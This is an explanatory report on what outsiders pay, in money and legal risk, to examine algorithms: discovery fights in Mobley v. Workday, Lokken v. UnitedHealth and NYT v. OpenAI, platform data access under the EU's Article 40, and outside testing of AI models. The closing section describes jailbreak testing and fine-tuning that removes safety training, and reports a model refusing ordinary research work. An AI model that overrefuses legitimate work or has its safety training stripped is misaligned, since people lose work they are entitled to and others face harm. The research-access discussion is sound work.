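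The district settled that October. According to Education Week (2017), it agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop dismissing teachers based on "unverifiable" scores. Education Week counted the case among more than a dozen that teachers' unions had filed around the country.

In all three cases, the plaintiffs could make progress by showing that an agency had not explained itself or followed proper procedure. This is close to the reversed burden of proof that Cen and Alur describe, in which an algorithm's owner loses by withholding evidence. Suing an agency is cheaper as a result, because the plaintiffs don't have to measure the algorithm's errors precisely. A private company owes job applicants no due process, so a plaintiff who sues one usually has to show what the algorithm did.

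### Class actions on contingency

Lawyers usually bring class actions on contingency, which means they pay the costs themselves and receive a share of the money if they win. In the overcharging example, the victims' combined expected gain was $1.5 million. A lawyer who keeps 30 percent expects a fee of $450,000 against costs of $200,000, so the case is worth bringing. If the owner's resistance doubles the cost and halves the chance of success, the expected fee falls to $225,000 against costs of $400,000, and the lawyer drops the case. The victims would still benefit from the lawsuit, because their expected recovery is $750,000.

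#### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's hiring software and says all of them rejected him. He sued Workday in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin rejected his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claim, which requires only that a neutral-looking practice disadvantage a protected group. Workday says that its tools assess qualifications and that employers decide whom to reject, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

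Employers submitted no figures of their own in the early discovery fights, so in May 2025 Mobley's lawyers asked Workday for the demographic data it had used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday said that no such data existed, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted this. She asked for further arguments about Workday's internal audits, but the plaintiffs never filed them.

In the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, January 2026), Judge Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had sent no subpoenas to employers, although they had received a customer list in October, and apparently had not downloaded entire volumes of documents. She asked whether they intended to "invest the resources required"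 or to bring in other lawyers who would. The lawyers blamed Workday for late and incomplete production, and the judge acknowledged that some production was still under way. The delay fits what the contingency model predicts for an expensive case, but it could also be ordinary mismanagement.

In the most important ruling, in May 2026, Judge Beeler held that attorney-client privilege covered Workday's bias tests, including the data, code and results. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, and the company said the tests' purpose was to provide legal advice. Workday had advertised its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but the judge ruled that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* reports that Judge Lin upheld the decision in June.

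One argument for this privilege is that companies that already fear what an audit might find would test even less if they had to give every result to the people suing them. But the ruling also lets a company tell customers that it tests for bias while hiding what it found. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, defense lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to put their bias testing under the direction of lawyers. Houston Harbaugh adds that a company that cites favorable results in its defense risks having to disclose the data.

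With the job applications, the plaintiffs' own expert could have looked for a gap without Workday's tests. Judge Beeler refused their request for these too. Under the contract, each employer owns its data, so Workday did not legally control the applications. The plaintiffs could subpoena the employers instead, but some employers they tried told them to ask Workday. Judge Beeler did order Workday to produce its federal filings on the makeup of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

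An expert could use the applications to answer the question very precisely. According to the plaintiffs, employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about 7.6 per 100 applications. By Lehr's rule, about 1.1 million applications per group would be enough to detect a gap of 0.1 percentage points in offer rates. The expert would also have to account for differences between jobs and know which employers had turned the tools on.

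More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. In November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to disband that group and reject the proposed class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its tools scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data from discovery didn't include it. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed tools and from nearly 500 that had not.

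The comparison between employers is a fair point against Mobley, since a biased tool should make some difference. But it relies on reports from people who joined a lawsuit, many of whom would report rejection either way. The lack of age data is weak evidence of whether the tools are biased. Subpoenaing the 112 employers would be a better test, and at an illustrative $10,000 each it would cost about $1.1 million. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, four years after Mobley sued.

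#### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The plaintiffs in *Lokken* have obtained much more. They allege that UnitedHealth, an insurer, used a program called nH Predict to cut off care for elderly patients recovering from illness or injury, overriding their doctors. UnitedHealth has said that the program only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions.

The 2023 complaint alleged that patients who appealed such denials won more than 90 percent of the time, but that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so these figures, even if accurate, don't show that 90 percent of all denials were wrong. Finding the true error rate would require a sample of denials that nobody appealed, and UnitedHealth holds those records.

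UnitedHealth first asked to divide discovery into phases, which would have delayed part of it. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025). The company then filed a 50-page brief opposing the plaintiffs' document requests. On March 9, 2026, the judge granted all or part of the requests in six of seven categories (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, Becker's Payer Issues).

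UnitedHealth got an extension to April 29 to produce tens of thousands of documents spanning nearly a decade, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Having won access to these documents, the plaintiffs' lawyers must pay people to read them all before they know whether they will earn anything.

UnitedHealth also asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs complained in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the request came more than a year after the deadline. UnitedHealth said it had not understood their theory of damages well enough to raise the defense earlier. On September 1, Judge Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add the defense and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts.

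*Lokken* differs from *Mobley* in who holds the evidence. UnitedHealth owned the program, employed the people who used it and kept the records, so one discovery order could cover all of them. Workday supplies its tool to hundreds of employers who hold the data themselves, which makes the system much harder to examine.

### *The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*

The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Its complaint included 100 examples of a model reproducing Times articles nearly word for word. OpenAI replied that training on public articles is lawful, that reproducing them was "a rare bug", and that the Times had used manipulative prompts to produce its examples.

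In the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, both sides needed evidence that only OpenAI had. The Times and the New York Daily News, which had also sued, searched the models' training data for their articles on two virtual machines that OpenAI provided. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when, in November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased search results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folders and file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to determine where their articles had been used. They said they had lost a week of work by lawyers and experts. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results on purpose, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

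The week's setback irritated the Times, but it could have ended the review for a public defender whose expert can charge at most $2,400 without special approval.

The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT's conversation records, to learn how often it reproduces articles for ordinary users. OpenAI had tens of billions of these records and proposed a random sample of 20 million, with names and other identifying details removed. The newspapers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. It argued that more than 99.99 percent of the 20 million had nothing to do with the case and that its users had not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read their conversations.

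This objection is serious because people tell ChatGPT about their health, marriages and legal problems, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches under code numbers instead of names, and New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. She called the users' privacy concerns sincere but treated them as one factor in the proportionality test, and held that they could not outweigh the sample's clear relevance and the small burden of producing it. She thought users were protected because the sample was a tiny share of the records, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order limited who could read the conversations. She also thought that conversations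 without any Times material could matter to OpenAI's defense, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, adding that a judge need not choose the least intrusive form of discovery.

OpenAI's own figure helps explain why the sample had to be so large. If 0.01 percent of the conversations were relevant, a sample of 20 million would contain about 2,000 relevant ones, while a sample of 20,000 would contain about two. Searching the conversations first would have exposed fewer people, but OpenAI would have run the searches, and a search for exact phrases would miss close paraphrases. A neutral expert could have run them instead, which seems the better compromise if the only question is how often ChatGPT copies articles, but the searches would not have shown how people use ChatGPT in general.

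The AOL comparison also has limits, because AOL published its records for anyone to download, whereas the ChatGPT records go to a few lawyers and experts who face penalties for leaking them. The users bear the remaining risk but have no say in the case.

The Times reported to shareholders that it spent $10.8 million on generative AI litigation in 2024 and another $4.4 million in the first three months of 2025. The 2024 figure is 27 times the fees that the Idaho judge awarded for four years of work, and more than 200 times what the ACLU paid to test the budget tool.

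The expense may be worthwhile. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the Times $20 million to $25 million a year to use its articles, according to The Wall Street Journal. A similar five-year agreement with OpenAI would be worth at least $100 million. A lawsuit costing $50 million would then pay for itself if it raised the chance of such an agreement by 50 percentage points, even without damages.

### What other people gain from these cases

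One defense of expensive lawsuits is that they help people who could never afford to bring one, and this is partly true of the Times's suit against OpenAI. Anyone can read the Times's 100 examples and OpenAI's acknowledgement that copying happens. The courts have also combined the case with those of other newspapers and of authors, so plaintiffs with less money can share some of the discovery. Later plaintiffs who want an AI company's conversation records can cite the rulings by Judges Wang and Stein, although those rulings don't bind other courts.

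But a precedent can also hurt later plaintiffs. Every company that sells hiring software can now use the privilege ruling in *Mobley* as a plan for keeping its bias tests secret. It would be unfair to blame the slow start by Mobley's lawyers, because a better-prepared plaintiff might have lost the same argument. Still, Galanter's point about repeat players applies, since Workday's lawyers and other vendors had reason to care about the rule itself, while Mobley mainly needed the data.

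Lawsuits by less wealthy plaintiffs can also benefit the public. In a lawsuit by three authors against Anthropic, a judge found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the resulting class action. The experience of Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who brought the Arkansas case, has been used more widely than many documents from better-funded cases. He later founded TechTonic Justice, which has joined a lawsuit over a similar algorithm in Nebraska, described in the National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*.

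Lawyers exchange discovery material privately, and it mostly stays with the parties. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the US Supreme Court upheld an order forbidding a newspaper to publish what it had obtained through discovery. The public gains a right to see evidence mainly when someone files it with the court, and even then a judge can seal it for a good enough reason. In the New York Times case, the protective order keeps the training data and conversations from everyone else, so outsiders can learn what the experts found only through public filings, testimony or a judge's opinion. In the Houston case, the opinion is public, but some exhibits remained under seal.

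Sealing protects legitimate interests, such as those of ChatGPT's users and of companies whose rivals would like to read their code. But protective orders often cover an expert's conclusions along with the secrets. A rival could not learn how to build a program from the finding that it recommends women three percentage points less often than men. Judges could require the parties to file such findings publicly and seal only the underlying material.

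If a case settles, the public may not even get a judge's opinion. If OpenAI paid the Times for a license, the two companies could keep the terms confidential. Protective orders also commonly require each side to return or destroy the other's documents when a case ends. The Times would have no duty to consider the authors and smaller publishers who might have used its evidence. Class actions are more open, because a judge must approve any settlement and the class members must be told its terms. Public agencies also can't keep as much secret, which is one reason the terms in Arkansas and Houston are known.

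A later plaintiff can sometimes obtain evidence covered by a protective order in an earlier lawsuit. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the federal appeals court for the western states said it strongly favors letting people in related lawsuits use such evidence. The later plaintiff must know the evidence exists, file their own lawsuit and ask the court for access before the documents are gone. Reusing the evidence saves the cost of producing and perhaps analyzing it again, but the plaintiff must still pay a lawyer to request it.

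## Researchers' access to data held by online platforms

Researchers who study social media usually aren't suing anyone, so they can't use discovery to get a platform's data. They can apply to a program run by the company, collect the data without its help, or, in the European Union, invoke a legal right to access it. The table compares what each route costs.

| Route | Money | Time | Who qualifies | Legal exposure |
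|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company program | From nothing to over $500,000 a year | Weeks or months for approval | Anyone the company accepts | Low for those who obey its terms |
| Scraping or donated data | Mostly programmers' time | Months to build, then constant repairs | Anyone with the skills | Account bans and lawsuits |
| EU right to non-public data | Staff time and secure computing | About four months for a first decision | Researchers whom a regulator approves | Legal duties to protect the data |

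### Company programs

In the early 2010s, Facebook gave outside software developers broad access to its users' data. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used this access for a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. The app also collected data about their Facebook friends, who had not agreed to it. Facebook later estimated that Kogan might have passed data on as many as 87 million people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Newspapers exposed the transfer in March 2018, and Facebook then cut back what outsiders could collect.

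The next month, Facebook agreed to share data with academics through a new body called Social Science One. Its founders, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, wanted to keep the company from choosing its own examiners. Foundations would pay for the research, academics would select the projects, and Facebook would supply the data without a right to approve the findings. King and Persily expected to have the data in two months, but it took 20, and during that time the foundations threatened to withdraw.

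The main dataset covered about 38 million links that people had shared on Facebook. To protect privacy, Facebook added random noise to the figures, a technique called differential privacy. If the noise is typically 1,000 views, it barely affects a link with a million views, but it hides almost everything about a link that 500 people saw. Studies of small communities therefore lose the most precision under this kind of protection.

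In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that a dataset Facebook had shared with researchers did not match a report the company had published about its most viewed content. Facebook admitted that it had left out about half of its US users, whose political leanings it could not classify, and apologized. The missing users were probably less interested in politics. If political links made up 10 percent of what the included users saw and 2 percent of what the missing users saw, the true share would be 6 percent, but the dataset would show 10 percent. Researchers had been using the data since February 2020, and Giglietto could catch the mistake only because he had another source to compare it with.

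CrowdTangle, an easy-to-use tool that Facebook bought in 2016, showed journalists and researchers, for free, which public posts were attracting the most comments, shares and reactions. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, used it to publish daily lists of the best-performing links, which conservative commentators often dominated. Facebook executives objected that the lists measured engagement rather than how many people saw a post. The objection was reasonable, because a post can draw many comments from a small audience.

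The company, by then called Meta, closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts, which addresses the executives' objection. But only academics and nonprofit researchers can apply to use it, so most newsrooms lost access.

Twitter had been the most generous large platform. From 2021 it let approved academics download 10 million posts a month for free through its programming interface (API). The company, now X, ended this free access in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). That spring it charged $100 a month for 10,000 posts, $5,000 for a million, and $42,000 for 50 million. A project that had used its full free allowance would have needed the $42,000 plan, which came to $504,000 a year.

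Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, said scammers were abusing free access. A fee deters scammers, but Twitter had already checked the identity and purpose of the academics it approved, so it could have exempted them.

Reuters reported that November on a survey of 167 researchers by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for data access. The researchers described 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. People whose work had suffered were probably more likely to respond, so the survey can't show what share of research on X stopped, but it shows that the change ended some projects.

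Admission to a program doesn't guarantee useful data either. The *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, included 27 researchers who had used a company program. Two received everything they requested, 16 received part of it and nine received nothing.

### Scraping and donated data

Researchers can instead scrape a platform (use software to collect what its pages display) or ask users to donate data from their accounts. Both methods let researchers choose what to collect, but the company can redesign its pages, ban the researchers' accounts or sue.

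New York University's Ad Observatory relied on data donated by volunteers. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy recruited thousands of people to install a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them each ad. The researchers could use this data to find political ads missing from Facebook's own public archive.

Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, cutting off their access to its ad archive tool and to CrowdTangle. The company said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The researchers answered that these people were advertisers, whose names Facebook already made public. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code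 and found that it did not collect the volunteers' posts or information about their friends. An official at the commission then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, ended a study of Instagram that used data donated by volunteers in summer 2021, after Facebook threatened it with legal action. Universities may not offer much protection. Their lawyers tend to advise against scraping, because they gain nothing by approving it and may share the blame if it goes wrong. Some researchers go ahead without formal approval and bear the risk personally, which is hardest for those without permanent jobs.

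Companies have reasons to ban all scraping of their platforms, even when they don't object to a particular researcher doing it. A blanket ban is easy to write and also covers competitors, whom they have better reasons to keep out. A researcher once got a large platform's informal permission to scrape it and asked for confirmation to show a journal, but the platform's lawyers advised against giving any.

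### What US courts have decided

*Sandvig v. Barr* challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and other researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious accounts, which the sites' terms of service forbade. They sued the US government in 2016 because they feared prosecution. Two of them, Wilson and Mislove, later audited pymetrics.

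In March 2020, Judge John Bates agreed with their reading of the statute, reasoning that otherwise website owners could write their own criminal law. He then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had to fear prosecution. His ruling doesn't bind other judges, but the Supreme Court also read the statute narrowly the following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*. The Court left open whether terms of service can ever determine who has authorization.

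Companies can still sue for breach of contract despite these rulings. hiQ, which scraped public LinkedIn profiles, persuaded an appeals court that this probably did not violate the computer-crime law, but it later lost on LinkedIn's contract claim and accepted a $500,000 judgment. In November 2024, X introduced terms that set damages for such a breach at $15,000 per million posts for anyone who collects more than a million in a day. If a court enforced that clause, scraping 50 million posts quickly could cost $750,000, about 18 times what X charged for a month's access to that many in 2023.

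In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, X sued a nonprofit that had scraped its posts for reports on hate speech. X argued that the case was an ordinary contract dispute. The nonprofit had agreed to terms that banned scraping and had used another organization's login to reach X data held by Brandwatch, an analytics company. X claimed tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required showing that the reports were false.

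Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit in March 2024 and wrote that its purpose was to punish the nonprofit for its speech. He found that advertisers had left because of the reports' content and that X could not recover that loss by suing over how the nonprofit had gathered the data. A platform that could show damage from the scraping itself, such as overloaded servers, might have a better case. The nonprofit also benefited from a California statute that lets judges end lawsuits over speech early and makes the losing plaintiff pay the other side's lawyers. X appealed the dismissal.

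Another group that examined X fared much worse in Texas. Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors conservative media, reported in 2023 that X had placed major companies' ads next to pro-Nazi posts. X sued, arguing that the group had manipulated its account's feed to produce those pairings, and a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit. Media Matters laid off staff in 2024, and The New York Times later reported that the group had run up about $15 million in legal fees fighting X and several government investigations. Few university departments could survive legal fees that large, even if they eventually won.

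### The privacy argument

Platforms have reason to be cautious about researchers. Aleksandr Kogan, who collected the Facebook data that Cambridge Analytica obtained, was an academic at the University of Cambridge. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion to settle privacy charges that followed the scandal. If giving one research team access carried even a 1 in 10,000 chance of another such penalty, the expected cost to the company would be $500,000, while most of the benefit of a good study would go to other people.

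But the commission accused Facebook of misleading users about their privacy settings, not of approving careful research. Kogan got the data through a service open to any app developer. Nobody had vetted his project or his commercial ties, and he could copy the data and give it to a client. The Cambridge Analytica case is therefore a strong argument against unsupervised access, but a much weaker one against letting approved researchers analyze data on a system they can't copy it from.

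The argument also depends on how sensitive the data is. A person's viewing history can reveal an illness or a sexual orientation, and removing the name may not protect that person, as the AOL case showed. Posts that anyone can read are less sensitive. X sells them, and a customer who pays $42,000 is not necessarily more careful with them than a researcher. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Weller said platforms had claimed that researchers would handle their data negligently, while regularly selling the same data to customers.

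Giving researchers access to platform data can also create security risks. If a researcher published the exact rules a platform uses to detect spam, spammers would adapt to them. Keeping the data on a secure computer doesn't fully prevent this, because the published findings can reveal the rules.

### Article 40, step by step

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes some of these decisions away from the platforms. It applies its strictest rules to services that 10 percent of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

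Article 40 of the act contains two separate rights. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the platform itself for data that is already public. This route is also open to researchers at nonprofits, as ANCOM's *Researchers’ access to data*, a guide from Romania's regulator, explains. Under Article 40(4), researchers apply to a national regulator for data that is not public, such as individual viewing histories, records of removed posts or the results of experiments on users. The procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) and opened in October 2025:

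1. The researcher decides what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete, and Weller called them superficial. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act* points out that researchers have to name specific data without knowing what a platform holds.
2. The researcher applies through an online portal, with a separate application for each platform. Every applicant must belong to a research organization, declare independence from relevant commercial interests and promise to publish the results for free. The application must also disclose the project's funding, explain why the study needs the data and describe how the team will protect it.
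3. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides within 80 working days, or later if it gives reasons. For most large platforms this is Coimisiún na Meán in Ireland. Researchers in the EU can apply through their own country's regulator, but its opinion isn't binding.
4. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data by a set date and under set conditions. It can require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that logs what researchers do and limits what they can copy.
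5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. It can say that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to decide.
6. A platform that still disagrees can request mediation at its own expense, which the regulator may decline, or go to court. In Ireland it can appeal under the Broadcasting Act, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's summary.

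With mediation, these deadlines add up to almost eight months, not counting extensions or a lawsuit.

A platform that objects to a request because the data includes trade secrets must substantiate the danger of disclosing it. The regulator then considers how likely and severe the harm would be and whether the conditions of access already reduce the risk. According to the regulation's preamble, commercial interests should affect how access is given and should not automatically block it. Martell Chubbs, by contrast, had to prove that he needed TrueAllele's code before the California court would even consider a protective order. Researchers must also show that they need the data, but a general explanation of the study and its methods can be enough.

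The regulation has no rule about who pays for a secure environment, but it requires the operator to provide enough computing power for the project. It also forbids platforms from restricting standard analysis software unless the regulator's order allows it. These terms are far better than Cybergenetics' offer of a read-only iPad.

### Applications and enforcement so far

*If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first refusals of a request for platform data. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 for failing five of seven requirements.

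One of the five requirements the team failed was proof that its members were researchers. All three worked full time at universities, but their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the regulator accepts, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The other four failures were more substantial and concerned commercial independence, security, the choice of data, and what the team would publish.

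Goanta and Iamnitchi prepared the application as they would a grant proposal, but concluded that it is a legal procedure. A team needs its university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, and two universities applying together also need a contract that divides liability for a leak. They don't think the standard is unreasonable for such sensitive data, but they regret applying before the regulators had published guidance.

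Few others have applied. In the Irish survey, 103 researchers planned to submit 448 applications within six months of the opening and 602 within a year. After almost seven months, regulators had received 49 in total, from Europe and beyond, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is 11 percent of what the survey's respondents alone had planned for the first six months. Some of the shortfall was predictable because people often don't carry out their plans, but the early refusals and missing guidance probably deterred applicants too.

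Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had received data by May 2026, although a Commission official said regulators were getting closer to granting access. In September, Weller said regulators still had not approved any application. Almost a year after the procedure opened, it was therefore still unknown how well the trade-secret rules work in practice.

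Access to public data has produced more results, but they vary by platform. Bruns reports that X rejects about three-quarters of applications while TikTok approves about three-quarters. A high approval rate does not guarantee good data, however, and Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research API incomplete and buggy. Democracy Reporting International's *Access Granted* reports that some platforms also impose daily limits or demand to review papers before publication. The group accepts that privacy law motivates many of these terms but considers pre-publication review clearly unreasonable. Such a review would let a company see criticism early and delay it.

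The Commission has treated this kind of obstruction as a violation. In October 2025 it issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* lists three grounds: the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark, the lack of transparency in its ad archive, and its failure to give researchers public data.

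X challenged the fine in court, and the US government has announced that it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. On July 15, 2026, the Commission accepted X's proposals for fixing the violations (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry out its plan for transparency and researcher access. The deadline is therefore mid-January 2027, almost four years after X ended free access for academics.

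### Who can use a legal right

A legal right to access removes the advantages that wealthy or well-connected researchers had, because researchers can apply without paying X's prices or winning a company's favor. Teams outside the EU can also apply if they study risks within the EU.

The remaining costs are largely fixed, which favors large institutions. Suppose a secure environment costs $200,000 a year to run. A university with 20 projects that need one pays $10,000 per project, while a university with a single project pays the full amount. Applications are also expensive. If each takes 300 hours of staff time at $70 an hour, it costs $21,000, and if one in four succeeds, a team spends an average of $84,000 per successful application. A university that has applied before can reuse its documents, and its chances probably improve.

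The Irish survey suggests that many researchers would struggle with these costs. Only 39 percent had access to a secure environment, and 16 percent had full funding for their planned applications. Funding was also the most commonly named barrier, at 58 percent. The survey spread through research networks, and 72 percent of respondents had accessed platform data before, so researchers in general are probably less prepared.

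According to the DSA Observatory's *Workshop Report*, some nonprofits said at a workshop that they receive funding one project at a time, which makes it hard to plan a data application far ahead. A grant may run out before the data arrives.

Shared services could reduce the gap. GESIS now advises applicants. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in a pilot program for Article 40, proposes standard frameworks for sharing data. A secure environment that many universities could use would spread the largest fixed cost among them. Researchers can also use the Commission's public database of platforms' content moderation decisions without applying, with free software for analyzing it (European Commission (2025)).

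Researchers in Britain have less access to platform data than those in the EU. Terzis and colleagues note that the Online Safety Act did not create an equivalent of the EU's vetted researchers. In September 2026, a taskforce of academics concluded that researchers in Britain still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

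Article 40 could still change which platforms researchers examine. Urman and colleagues found very few audits of TikTok or Instagram, and both are among the five platforms that respondents to the Irish survey most wanted to study. It may have less effect on which harms they study. Elections, public debate and public security were the main focus for 42 percent of respondents, compared with 8 percent for public health and the protection of children, and 3 percent for people's physical and mental well-being.

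## Testing AI models from outside: access, data, computing power and legal risk

ChatGPT's conversations with other people are private, so researchers can't scrape them the way they can scrape public posts from X. To learn how an AI model behaves, an outsider usually has to open an account and ask it questions. This takes minutes and needs no court order or regulator, so it is far easier than getting to see TrueAllele's code, although the company that sells the account can close it.

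### What a paid account allows

An examiner with an account for a model's programming interface can send thousands of prompts automatically and score the answers with a program. Some companies also reveal the probability the model gave each word, or let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Outsiders have found serious flaws this way. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites weaknesses that appeared when users wrote in less common languages, and ways to remove a model's safety training through the company's own fine-tuning service.

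Looking for flaws in a model often violates its developer's terms of service. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and examiners have to try jailbreaks to find out whether they work. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, among others, prohibited trying jailbreaks when Longpre and colleagues reviewed them.

Companies enforced these terms unevenly. OpenAI was often lax, but Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing pictures. Fees lost to repeated suspensions soon add up to hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard if the company has blocked the old credit card and email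 address. Most academics are hurt more by losing an account that their other projects depend on.

Refusals can also spoil a test. Researchers described several in the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay on an online forum. A long-term strategy researcher at Forethought said that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked their work "reasonably often", even when they were only reviewing documents. Another got a refusal to a question about the design of small models, but someone who asked similar questions in fresh conversations had no trouble. An examiner often can't tell whether the model declined to answer or a separate filter stopped the prompt. Charnock and colleagues add that these safeguards can hide a model's capabilities, and that query limits can leave an examiner with too few answers for a statistically significant result.

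A company may also update its model during a test. An examiner who tested men's résumés before the update and women's after it can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of the update. Once the company retires the old version, nobody can repeat the test. The company can then dismiss the result as out of date, as Amazon did when Buolamwini and Raji tested its face-analysis software.

### The safe-harbor proposal

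In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, was a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow set rules for reporting flaws. Meta and Anthropic had already made such promises for security research, but each kept the "sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith. The proposal would have taken that decision away from them. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety.

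Under the second promise, a technical safe harbor, companies would not suspend researchers' accounts. This is harder to keep because a company that sees a customer asking for help with a weapon has to act before it knows who the customer is. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities and nonprofits vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, companies could explain each suspension and let researchers appeal. At the time, Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they reviewed.

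Criminals might claim to be researchers to get these protections. The protection from lawsuits seems to address this adequately, since it would cover only people who could later show that they had followed the rules. Protection for accounts would depend on how applicants are vetted, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies might accept only a few partners and leave out their critics.

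Their evidence that fear deters research is thin. It comes from informal conversations among people who were already doing such work, so it can't show how many others gave up. Their most concrete legal example involves The New York Times, which has plenty of lawyers. OpenAI tried to get the newspaper's lawsuit dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

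More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by six of the original authors, concluded that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. Many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

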